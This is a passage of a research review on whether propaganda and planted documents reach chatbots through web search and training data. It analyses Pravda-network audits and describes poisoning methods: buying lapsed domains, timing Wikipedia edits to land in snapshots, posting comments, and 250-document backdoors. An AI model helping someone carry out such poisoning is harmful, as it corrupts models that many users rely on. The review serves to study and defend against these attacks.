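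Private crawls can also reach further. *Cloudflare Radar Special Report*, an unsigned page that cites Cloudflare's data, says that Google's search crawler saw over 700 times as many different pages as CCBot. Google may not be able to train on all of them, since publishers can use robots.txt to refuse AI training while still allowing search. Other companies' crawlers are losing access. Cloudflare reported that GPTBot reached 28.97% of its sites, down from 35.46% a year earlier, as more customers blocked it.

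Retrieval fills some of the remaining gaps, because fewer sites block crawlers that fetch pages to answer a user's question. Among the top million sites, 6.5% blocked the one ChatGPT uses, while 10.6% blocked GPTBot, which collects training data. But retrieval helps only when the assistant searches, and Cloudflare's new default settings also block some of the bots that act for users.

Missing sources affect smaller developers and open projects the most. They rarely have the money for licenses or a large crawler, and the open corpora they use come almost entirely from Common Crawl. If they also honor refusals retroactively, as Fan and colleagues did in their experiment, they lose the older articles too. This may hardly matter for a general assistant. A university team building a medical model from open data would have more reason to worry, because the closed sites include major health publishers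 whose material the team may not be able to get elsewhere.

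## Has coordinated propaganda reached the data that chatbots learn from?

When newspapers block crawlers, they leave gaps that propagandists have good reason to fill. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin news in dozens of languages. Its pages have reached Common Crawl, and chatbots sometimes cite them after finding them in a web search. Nobody has yet shown that a commercial chatbot learned from them in training.

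### Who runs the Pravda network, and who reads it

The 2026 Czech news report *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* ("Millions of news items as food for chatbots"), published by Centrum.cz, names Yevgeny Shevchenko as the network's founder and operator. He is a web developer from Crimea who registered a company called TigerWeb in 2019. The report relies on a biography by EK StratCom Centre, a group of exiled Russian professionals who advise Western governments. Shevchenko began building the network after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and 41 new domains went online between April and December 2022. The European Union sanctioned him in July 2025.

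The sites mostly copy and translate what Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin accounts have already published. Katharina Bews, a data journalist at the German broadcaster NDR, analyzed hundreds of thousands of articles on the German site and found that 80% of the sources were Telegram channels. DW, another German broadcaster, describes awkward wording in the articles and typical mistakes in converting Cyrillic to the Latin alphabet. According to Baltic Sentinel's *The Kremlin Has Infiltrated Western Chatbots, Including ChatGPT*, the network publishes in at least 46 languages.

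The usual figure for the Pravda network's output, 3.6 million articles in 2024, comes from the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation. It looks like an estimate scaled up from a daily rate, since the group also reported more than 10,000 articles a day, and 10,000 a day comes to 3.65 million a year. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* counts just over 3.7 million articles in total, though it leaves out some sites aimed at Ukraine. France (394,400) and Germany (376,700) received the most. The pace also varies. NDR found more than 800,000 articles on the German site over three years, or about 730 a day, but only about 100 a day in June 2026.

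Few people seem to read the articles. Basic Thinking (2025), a German technology site, describes their organic reach as low, and Bews concluded that their main audience is chatbots. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, had made the same argument in a March 2025 report. Basic Thinking also quotes a boast that "we" can change AI worldwide by spreading Russian narratives.

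That boast is evidence of somebody's ambition, but low readership is only weak evidence that the sites target chatbots, because a website meant for people may also fail to attract them. The English site publishes a sitemap, a list of its pages that helps crawlers find them, but many sites do this just to appear in search results. Propagandists also have reasons to exaggerate. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that Kremlin campaigns often overstate their influence to justify their budgets.

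### Did the chatbot learn the story or look it up?

A chatbot that repeats a Pravda story may have learned it in training or found it through a search seconds earlier, and the answer alone rarely shows which. If the answer links to a Pravda page, the chatbot looked the page up, although it may have cited the page only to dispute it. If the false claim is newer than the model's training data, the chatbot must have got it from a search or from the question itself. Researchers have to test a model without search to find out what it learned in training.

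Many accounts of NewsGuard's audit don't distinguish between propaganda that chatbots retrieve from the web and propaganda in their training data. NewsGuard's report, which the AI Incident Database has reposted, described the network as infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data" and flooding search results and web crawlers. But Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) and a policy summary, the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, presented the audit as showing that Pravda articles had entered the training data. The audit can't support that conclusion because NewsGuard tested only the chatbots' answers.

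### Why one audit found 33% and another found 5%

NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims from the network, and the chatbots repeated the claims in about 33% of their answers. PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein* reports that all ten repeated some of the claims and that seven cited Pravda articles directly. Baltic Sentinel reports 56 citations.

Alyukov and colleagues got much lower figures in April 2025. They asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 the same 13 questions, each four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site. Only four answers (1%) used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

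The choice of questions explains part of the gap. Three of the 13 questions were about broad claims that major news outlets had already debunked, and none of the 96 answers referred to a Pravda site. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit, and 14 of 160 answers (9%) referred to one. The last five were about details found only in Pravda stories, such as names and figures in tales about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, and 20 of 160 answers (12.5%) referred to a Pravda site. An auditor can therefore raise the rate by asking about more obscure claims. Such questions help find weaknesses, but the results are a poor guide to what an ordinary user will see.

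The second difference is in the scoring. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard counted answers as repetition even if the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. In a 2024 NewsGuard audit of 570 answers, 152 repeated a false claim outright and 29 repeated it with a disclaimer, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*. The headline rate of 31.75%, which the security site Lawfare reports, includes both groups. Excluding the answers with disclaimers would lower it to 26.7%. If the 2025 audit had a similar mix, this rule accounts for only about five percentage points.

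These two differences together may not explain the whole gap. Even if all 21 false answers that Alyukov and colleagues found had come from the five NewsGuard questions, only 13% of the answers to those questions would have been false, far below NewsGuard's 33%. The two audits also covered different chatbots, and Alyukov and colleagues used only some of NewsGuard's questions. NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts or its scoring rules, so outsiders can't work out how much each difference contributed.

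### Gaps in coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results to data voids, which are topics with so few reliable pages that poor ones dominate search results. If a Pravda article is the only page that mentions a particular laboratory, a chatbot searching for that laboratory will find the article. They contrast this explanation with LLM grooming, which means publishing large amounts of text so that language models will repeat it. If grooming had worked, they argue, Pravda references would have appeared in response to all kinds of questions.

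The argument is persuasive for training, because a model that had absorbed the network's version of the war would probably repeat it on familiar topics too. It's less persuasive for search, because a search engine is likely to rank a Pravda page highly only where better pages are scarce. The network translates almost everything it finds into 46 languages, so it will fill some of these data voids even if its operators don't target them.

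Most of the false answers in this study didn't visibly come from Pravda. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, whereas almost all the references to Pravda sites came from Copilot. The other false answers could have come from different websites, from training, or from a chatbot's tendency to go along with the question. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the chatbots made them up, because several chatbots supported the same false claims when asked the same questions. A common source would produce that pattern, but the study can't identify the source.

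### Three tests from 2026

Newer tests used different questions and counting methods. In July 2026 the US public radio network NPR worked with NewsGuard on *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which covered false claims spread by Russia, China and Iran. Demos, a British think tank, tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian operation that poses as a human rights group and is under EU sanctions. Miller (2026), who led that study, summarizes it in *AI Manipulation*. NDR checked whether chatbots cited the Pravda network, and Centrum.cz reports the result.

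| | NPR and NewsGuard | Demos | NDR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots or models | 6 | 5 | not reported |
| Questions | 30, on 15 false claims | on 50 claims from ten articles | 30 |
| Good answers | about three quarters debunked the claim | 52% rebutted the claim | 28 of 30 didn't cite the Pravda network |
| Bad answers | about a quarter failed or were muddled | 16.6% served the operation's aim | 2 of 30 cited it |
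| In between | counted as bad | 30.9% discussed the claim without flagging the source | none |

NPR asked about each claim twice, once neutrally ("did this happen?") and once as if the claim were true ("why did this happen?"). It counted an answer as a success only if the answer challenged the claim at the start, analyzed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI, for example, attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Meta AI mentioned in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it couldn't find official confirmation, but NPR didn't count that as a debunking.

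All 15 claims first appeared after December 2025 began, so most were probably too recent to be in the chatbots' training data. The failures are therefore mainly evidence about search rather than training. The chatbots did better than search engines in one respect, since the first page of search results more often contained nothing relevant except the false claim. A chatbot can compare sources or detect that a story comes only from state media. But the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the ordinary links, and Microsoft Bing's summaries usually failed to debunk the claims. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context.

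The Demos figures also depend heavily on the questions asked. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* argues that Demos asked leading questions about made-up stories and didn't prove that anyone had designed the websites to fool AI models. Demos reports that 98% of the operation's pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that unreliable sites rarely refuse these crawlers anyway.

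NDR's result is reassuring but imprecise. NDR found two citations in 30 queries, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 22%, a range that includes the 8% that Alyukov and colleagues found. Counting citations also misses answers that present established facts as one side of a dispute. In a seven-question test by the researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi, which Centrum.cz also describes, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok did this in 5 to 19% of cases, though they never openly endorsed Russian propaganda. Similarly, Alyukov and colleagues found that about a third of the answers that mentioned Pravda sites without supporting the claim treated those sites as part of a landscape of "conflicting reports".

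### How one page can reach several chatbots at once

Assistants that send similar queries to the same search engine will read many of the same pages. Using different engines reduces this overlap if they rank pages differently, but ranking matters little in a data void. If only one page on the web covers a topic, every engine that has indexed the page will return it.

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmless falsehoods. They invented claims about 56 topics on which a search found little or nothing, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and published one page for each. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in neutral, excited and skeptical tones. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, nearly always as a citation. The table shows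 how the rate depended on where the page was published.

| Location of the planted page | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Established site, more than six years old (20 pages) | 38% | 78% | 52% |
| New site, submitted to Google by hand (21 pages) | 43% | 14% | 30% |
| New site, left for search engines to discover (15 pages) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This is the best evidence so far that a single page can reach several companies' chatbots. Guerra and colleagues don't report how often two chatbots used the same page, but their totals imply a minimum. On the established site, Gemini's answers included the planted page in 47 of 60 cases and Sonar Pro's in 31 of 60. Those add up to 78, which is 18 more than 60, so both chatbots must have used or linked to the same page in at least 18 cases. The large differences between the columns suggest that the chatbots don't all search the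 same way, which should limit the overlap.

Switching chatbots or asking skeptically had no clear effect on whether the page appeared, although the experiment was too small to detect modest effects. Asking skeptically did make warnings more common. Of the 149 answers that used or cited planted content, 40 (27%) expressed some doubt. The other 109, about 22% of all answers, passed on the invented claim with no warning.

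Each question already contained the invented claim or term, as if someone had told the user to look it up, so these rates don't apply to ordinary questions. The rates were highest for claims tied to recent events and lowest for loaded questions that assumed a conspiracy, as much political propaganda does. The page features that marketers recommend for attracting chatbots, such as statistics, citations and an early summary, made no clear difference. This is a reason to doubt Miller's view that dense statistics and elaborate attributions help the Russian operation's pages pass as authoritative.

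Chatbots mostly find good sources on better-covered topics. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that most of the sources four assistants cited were highly credible, although the assistants did worst on the war in Ukraine and climate change.

### Propaganda that arrives through other sites

A company can block the Pravda network's domains, but the same stories may still come from other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Pravda links in the source lists of Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts on X. The Demos team found 437 different links to the Russian operation's content across a group of sites that reinforced one another. When content spreads this way, a chatbot can mistake a single source for many independent ones.

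In *SWARM*, by Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), trained coders read 2,183 search results in nine languages and marked those that supported a common Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of known propaganda sites missed most of the marked pages, because mainstream outlets carried such content too. Language models that read the text did better, but even the strongest had an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 would mean it flagged every marked page and no others. Smaller models often flagged pages that discussed a narrative without supporting it.

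A shared reference source can spread a political claim even if nobody floods the web. In *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, Lautman describes a software engineer who asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for maps of Ukraine. All three colored Crimea as Russian. He traced this partly to Natural Earth, a free map database that many programs use and that lists Russia as Crimea's sovereign. Lautman sees this as part of a deliberate Russian effort, but she gives no evidence that Russia influenced the database, and its makers may simply record who controls a territory. Either way, a shared source could explain why three companies' models gave the same disputed answer.

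### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

Some of the network's pages are in Common Crawl, a web archive that developers use for training data. DFRLab found only 37 articles from the network's English site in the entire archive as of November 2024, but roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks that Common Crawl's software had begun to rank the site as more valuable. The links from Wikipedia may have contributed to this.

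Those 40,000 pages are about one in 7.5 million of the 300 billion that Common Crawl says it holds, and curation would remove many of them. Graf and colleagues put pages with planted comments through the Dolma 3 filters. If the filters removed the same share of the 40,000, about 2,200 would remain, though the share could be much higher or lower for news articles. The 40,000 also includes only English pages, and the network has published more for French and German readers.

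A network's pages can be a tiny share of the whole archive and still be a large share of the pages on an obscure subject. If 30 of the 40 pages about an alleged laboratory in Armenia come from one network, most of what a model can learn about it comes from that network. The data void that affects search results would then affect training too.

Developers have found Russian propaganda in public corpora. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde built a model for 34 European languages from CulturaX, FineWeb2 and other web datasets. Tilde blocked sanctioned and blacklisted domains, including the Pravda network's, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text. It therefore sorted the Russian documents into 200 topics and removed those about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues, about 5% of the total. Because this removed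 whole topics, including any accurate pages, the 5% doesn't show how much of the text was propaganda. Tilde also didn't train a second model without these filters, so we don't know what the removed text would have changed.

### What one model had memorized

DFRLab also tested for learning directly. It ran a memorization test on Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta.

| Text | What Common Crawl held | Result |
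| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles from the English Pravda site | 37 in November 2024, about 40,000 in November 2025 | no meaningful test possible |
| An article from January 2023 by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | at least 17 copies saved in 2023 | completed almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site run by Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign | nearly 10,000 pages | not reproduced |
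| News pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms that distribute state media under other names | pages without article text | not reproduced |
| A press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, of a kind that Glassbridge sites also carry | press releases saved with their text | completed almost word for word |

Llama's training data ends in December 2023, and nearly all the archived Pravda pages are newer. The audit therefore shows that the network's text is available for training, but it can't show that any model has learned it. DFRLab chose Llama because few base models of that size are public, and acknowledges that Llama is about two generations behind the best current systems.

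The RT result is good evidence that Meta trained on that article, possibly through copies on other sites. But RT is openly state-funded, so this case is closer to the state-coordinated news in Chinese training data than to a covert network. DFRLab didn't test whether the article also changed the model's answers to questions about the laboratories.

DFRLab takes the Doppelganger result as a sign that pages in Common Crawl don't always end up in the training data. That is true, but the test can't show whether these pages were left out. Meta may have filtered them out, or Llama may have trained on each one too few times to recite it.

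DFRLab goes further than its evidence when it writes that training data "has already been compromised" and that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew" future answers. The first claim rests on the RT article and the press releases, and the second is a forecast. DFRLab cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model, but that result may not apply to political claims. Accurate text can also affect models, and NPR reports research suggesting that they handle false claims much better when their training data includes fact-checking articles.

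A better test would use a model trained on data from 2025 or later. The network copies its stories, so a passage that matches a Pravda page might have come from RT or a Telegram channel instead. The network's clumsy translations could help identify the source, as the microscopy phrase did for scanned papers. If models from two companies reproduced the same garbled name from a Pravda page, both models had probably trained on the network's text.

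### What leaked plans show about intent

The clearest evidence that anyone deliberately writes for chatbots is a set of 73 documents about the work of the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under US, British and EU sanctions. Bloomberg obtained the documents, which date from May 2023 to April 2026. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* ("Russia tried to teach chatbots to promote its narratives"), a Ukrainian account of Bloomberg's report, describes a plan for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. Staff were to edit at least 100 items a month to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms.

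Another proposal, made less than two months before Armenia's parliamentary election, was for a site that imitated Wikipedia. Bloomberg found three such sites, all created in January, which their hosting company later blocked. The documents are good evidence of what the agency offered to do, but a contractor has an incentive to make its offers sound ambitious. Glavcom's account contains no evidence that any chatbot learned from the pages or cited them.

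The word "train" may also be used loosely here. Kateryna Sedova, a former US State Department official, told Bloomberg that the agency tries to hack search engines by filling them with pages that refer to one another, to reach popular chatbots indirectly. If she is right, even the people writing for machines are mainly trying to influence what chatbots look up, rather than the data they are trained on.

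## Could an attacker plant documents in a web snapshot?

The Pravda network got about 40,000 pages into Common Crawl just by publishing them on its own site. An attacker might prefer to put text on sites that other people run, where readers are less likely to object to it and blocklists are less likely to exclude it. Data poisoning means deliberately placing material in training data to change how a model behaves. Researchers have studied several ways to do this. Their measurements suggest that some would work, although most of the planted text would be lost before training. They measured and simulated these attacks without poisoning any public data, so their success rates are estimates.

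### When an address changes hands

Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and anyone training on one has to download the content themselves. Their makers publish lists because full copies would take too much storage or cause privacy and copyright problems. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that the person who made the list and the people who download from it later may see different content at the same address. They use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this difference.

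Split-view poisoning works because people rent domain names. If a domain's holder stops paying, someone else can buy it and choose what every address on it returns, while the dataset's published list of addresses stays the same. LAION-400M and COYO-700M each list hundreds of millions of images with captions. Carlini and colleagues found that they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either dataset by buying $60 worth of lapsed domains, or about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M.

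Older lists are more exposed, because more of their domains have lapsed. In a dataset from 2010, 6.48% of the images were on expired domains, compared with 0.29% in a large one from 2022. But even a new list can be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for under $1,000.

To find out whether people still download from these lists, the researchers bought some of the lapsed domains and recorded who requested the missing images. They answered every request with an error, but counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, and found none. The only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who was using it to show advertisements.

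Split-view poisoning can't change an existing Common Crawl snapshot, because the snapshot contains the pages themselves. If a dataset is instead a list of URLs, only developers who download the content after the attacker buys a listed domain get the attacker's version. The attack therefore affects developers less uniformly than a bad page in a stored snapshot, which reaches everyone who uses that snapshot.

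### When a snapshot catches a bad edit

Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, about half of it within five minutes. But Wikipedia doesn't allow developers to crawl its live site, and instead publishes complete copies on a regular schedule. If an article contains a false sentence when Wikipedia copies it, the sentence stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live site a minute later. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for an attack that times an edit to be included in a snapshot.

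An attacker can time an edit to land shortly before an article is copied because Wikipedia announces when each round of copying begins and works through its articles in a predictable order. The researchers could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about half an hour. In their data, about 32% of reversals of bad edits took more than an hour. From these figures, they estimated that at least 6.5% of malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in the snapshot.

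An attacker couldn't realistically corrupt 6.5% of Wikipedia, because that would mean vandalizing every article. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans abusive users, which the 6.5% estimate doesn't account for. Even getting a few hundred false edits into a snapshot would take several thousand attempts. The estimate is also untested, because the researchers considered harmful edits unethical and worked only from Wikipedia's public records.

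Smaller editions of Wikipedia are often more exposed. Of the 35 other languages Carlini and colleagues examined, 22 had a higher estimate than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. A smaller edition takes less time to copy, so the timing of the copying is easier to predict. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones. Speakers of less common languages may therefore be more exposed to planted text, as they are to state media.

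Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers about both problems. The maintainers of six image datasets then began to publish a digital fingerprint of each image, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check these fingerprints. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no fingerprints. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the researchers don't report any change to its snapshots.

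The paper's reviewers objected that the attacks work only where standard protections against tampering are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that these protections had been missing from every large dataset of the previous decade. The objection is fair for images, since a fingerprint can prove that an image has changed, but ordinary web pages change all the time for legitimate reasons. The researchers acknowledge that Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editor to notice a malicious change.

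### Comments on other people's pages

An attacker could also post comments under other people's articles. Each comment has only a small chance of ending up in a training corpus, but the web has a great many comment sections. To estimate that chance, Graf and colleagues developed a method called HALFLIFE, which multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts outside text) × P(extraction keeps the text) × P(curation keeps the page)

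0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

For the first probability, the researchers looked for comment systems on 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl release and found them on 3.4%. The other two come from their test with replaced comments, in which text extraction kept 71.9% of the replacements and 5.5% of those pages then passed the Dolma 3 filters.

The chance of inclusion is therefore about 0.13%, or roughly 1 in 740. In one experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, meaning behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. At a 0.13% chance of inclusion, an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to get that many documents into the finished corpus.

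This figure overstates an attacker's work in one way, because it counts pages picked at random from the crawl. Fewer than 6,500 of the 190,000 would have a comment section, and the attacker could skip the rest.

Other obstacles would make the attack harder than HALFLIFE implies:

- Many sites require an account. In a larger sample of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429 (23%) had a form that let people post without one.
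- Moderators and spam filters would remove some comments. Graf and colleagues couldn't measure this, because these defenses don't show up in a page's saved code.
- The crawler has to save the page after the comment appears. HALFLIFE starts with pages that Common Crawl has already saved and leaves out the chance that it will return in time.

The researchers posted comments on test sites they had set up on their own computers, and confirmed that the text appeared in the page's code and survived extraction. Those sites used default settings that allowed anonymous comments, so the test doesn't show how often a real site would accept an anonymous comment.

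Comments can get through curation because filters usually score the whole page, so if the article is good enough to keep, the comments below it stay too. In one test, Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using feedback on which earlier versions had passed. Survival did not improve significantly, perhaps because the rest of the page mostly decides the outcome. An attacker may therefore gain little by polishing a comment, but the filter is also unlikely to remove a page over one false comment.

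### Is that more than Wikipedia?

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%). Earlier research on poisoning concentrated on known sources such as Wikipedia, so the comparison is a good argument for studying the rest of the web as well. But 0.13% is the maximum, and to reach it in a release as large as August 2026's, an attacker would have to comment on all of the roughly 73 million pages with a comment section.

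The two percentages also have different bases, since the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before curation and Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of the documents left afterward. Because curation removes most pages, the surviving comment pages would make up more than 0.13% of the finished corpus. But the planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, so they would be a much smaller share of the text than of the documents.

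### Why advertisements don't work

Buying advertisements probably wouldn't get an attacker's text into Common Crawl, even though anyone can pay to place them on thousands of sites whose owners never review them. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty. Advertising networks fill a slot only when a visitor's browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run them.

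A crawler that runs scripts wouldn't help the attacker much. The researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser, and about 76% of the slots then held a separate frame, whose contents don't become part of the page's text. Another 5.6% had text in the page itself, but it was all stray code or links that Google had generated, and none came from an advertiser.

The chance that extraction keeps an advertiser's text is therefore close to zero, so the product of the three probabilities is too, however many advertisements someone buys. This applies only to automated advertising. Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles, which publishers place on their pages as ordinary text.

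### Deliberately bad text in real snapshots

Some deliberately bad text has already reached Common Crawl, though not through any of these routes. People who object to AI training have built tools that feed machine-made pages to crawlers. Some tools produce endless nonsense to waste a crawler's time, and others produce fluent text and computer code with deliberate errors. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched Common Crawl for output from eight websites reported on Reddit to be running such tools.

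The researchers found 564 different documents from three of the websites in the six releases from January to June 2026. All three sites belonged to the tools' developers. The other five sites left nothing in the archive, often for ordinary reasons. For example, one blocked AI crawlers and another produced its text with scripts. The researchers also found one page of nonsense, captured in early 2025, in the finished FineWeb corpus.

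These numbers are tiny for releases that hold billions of pages, and only 14 of the 564 documents came from the service that plants deliberate errors. The rest were nonsense, which is more likely to waste a developer's resources than to teach a model a false claim. The study also didn't test whether the documents had changed any model. But unlike the simulated comments in HALFLIFE, these documents are real, and they show that deliberately bad text can get into a public snapshot and sometimes into a finished corpus.

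Zhang and colleagues also tested whether curation would catch the errors. Human reviewers found mistakes, such as broken logic or commands that don't exist, in 66.5% of the code samples they checked from the service. Yet 93.6% of the service's code passed the filters used to build a public code corpus, close to the 95.0% for ordinary code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The researchers conclude that curation checks a document's format but not whether its content is correct.

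### From one snapshot to many developers

Few developers who download a public snapshot could find a planted document in it by hand. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoors, describes fully vetting public data as impractical for any single organization. Developers therefore depend on automatic curation, and how many models a planted document reaches depends partly on how similar their methods are.

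By HALFLIFE's figures, a comment on a page in the snapshot has about a 4% chance (0.719 × 0.055) of getting through both extraction and curation. Suppose an attacker has placed 25 comments in the snapshot and five developers use it. Each developer then has about a 64% chance of training on at least one comment. The table compares developers whose curation methods each keep 4% of the comments, independently of one another, with developers who all use the same method.

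| Outcome | Five independent methods | One shared method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All five developers train on at least one comment | 10% | 64% |
| Some do and some don't | 89% | 0% |
| None do | 1% | 36% |

A shared method makes it much more likely that all the developers are affected, and also that none are. The average number of affected developers is the same in both columns.

Independent methods hardly help against a much larger attack, or with any claim that appears on many pages. If the snapshot held 6,300 planted comments, each developer would get about 250 of them.

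How far this applies to the largest commercial models is unknown. Graf and colleagues tested one open pipeline, designed for English, and the leading companies' private filters could keep much more or much less than 4%. A company may, for example, avoid low-quality sites or rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed nearly all the garbled text that Graf and colleagues planted, but most claims in ordinary prose survived.

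Secrecy gives these companies some protection, because an attacker can't test planted text against filters that outsiders haven't seen. Developers of open corpora publish their sources and filters, which lets researchers find weaknesses but also helps attackers. Graf and colleagues raise this concern too, but they failed to improve the survival of comments by rewriting them, which suggests that access to a filter doesn't always help an attacker much.

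## Would the same planted documents change many different models?

Suppose an attacker gets the same few hundred documents into several developers' training data. There is good evidence that the number of documents needed to plant a very simple behavior hardly changes with the size of the model. Planting an opinion takes more text and has a smaller effect, most of which post-training may remove. The effect on models that rival companies train in different ways is much less clear, because most experiments have used a single training recipe.

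### What 250 documents did

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The amount of training text grew with model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter, though some of the smaller models got half or double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and trained each combination three times.

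The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no clear difference.

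Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain share of the training data. At a share of 0.1%, poisoning the largest model would take 260 million tokens, but the 250 documents contained only about 420,000. If Souly and colleagues are right, these attacks don't get harder as training datasets grow.

In a second experiment, the researchers continued the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. The attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even though their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had spread the poisoned examples through the earlier training.

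### Why 250 documents may not change a belief

The figure of 250 documents comes from Souly and colleagues, who planted reactions to a trigger that ordinary users would never type. They didn't test beliefs, so we can't use the figure to estimate how many documents it takes to make a model believe something.

A made-up trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus, so nothing contradicts the 250 planted examples of it. Belief manipulation, which means making a model favor a claim or a company in ordinary use, without a trigger, is harder because the planted text competes with everything else written on the topic. Suppose 10,000 pages compare two aircraft makers, and half favor each. Another 250 pages in favor of one maker would raise its share from 50% to only 51.2%. If there had been only 50 pages, also evenly split, the same 250 would raise it to 92%.

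Graf and colleagues tested belief manipulation in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They planted short passages that favored Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna, at rates of 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001% of the training tokens. They showed each model pairs of sentences that differed only in which company they favored, and recorded how often it rated the attacker's version as more likely. A model with no preference would score 50%.

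At the lowest rate, the largest model saw about 520,000 planted tokens, slightly more than in Souly's 250 documents, which reliably planted a backdoor in much larger models. Here, the planted text had only a modest effect on a preference. The model scored 63.7%, compared with 52.5% for a clean model of the same size. After instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example conversations, the gap was only 2.3 points.

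Competition from other text doesn't fully explain the difference. The 65-million-parameter model at the 0.01% rate and the 709-million-parameter model at the 0.001% rate were each trained on roughly 270,000 planted tokens, but the larger model was also trained on about 11 times as much ordinary text. Scores rose by 9.5 points in the small model and 11.1 in the large one, whereas simple dilution would have made the effect much weaker in the large one. With ten times as many planted tokens, scores rose by 18.6 and 17.6 points. So before post-training, the number of planted tokens seems to matter more than their share of the text for preferences too.

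The testing method may be partly responsible. Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the same format as the planted passages, such as a question followed by an answer. Little ordinary text about Boeing has that format, so it may have worked a bit like a trigger.

A few hundred documents could still plant a belief about an obscure subject, because there is little other text to compete with them. For example, the Llama model that Waight and colleagues biased with 6,400 state-scripted articles had previously been trained on very little Chinese text. Graf studied only famous companies, so her results probably understate what an attacker could do with an unknown one.

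### What survives post-training

People mostly use assistants rather than base models, so a planted behavior matters much less if post-training removes it. The experiments gave conflicting results on how often that happens.

| Experiment | Parameters | What the researchers planted | After post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Souly and colleagues | 600 million to 13 billion | gibberish after a trigger | not reported |
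| Souly and colleagues | 6.9 billion | a switch to German after a trigger | almost gone |
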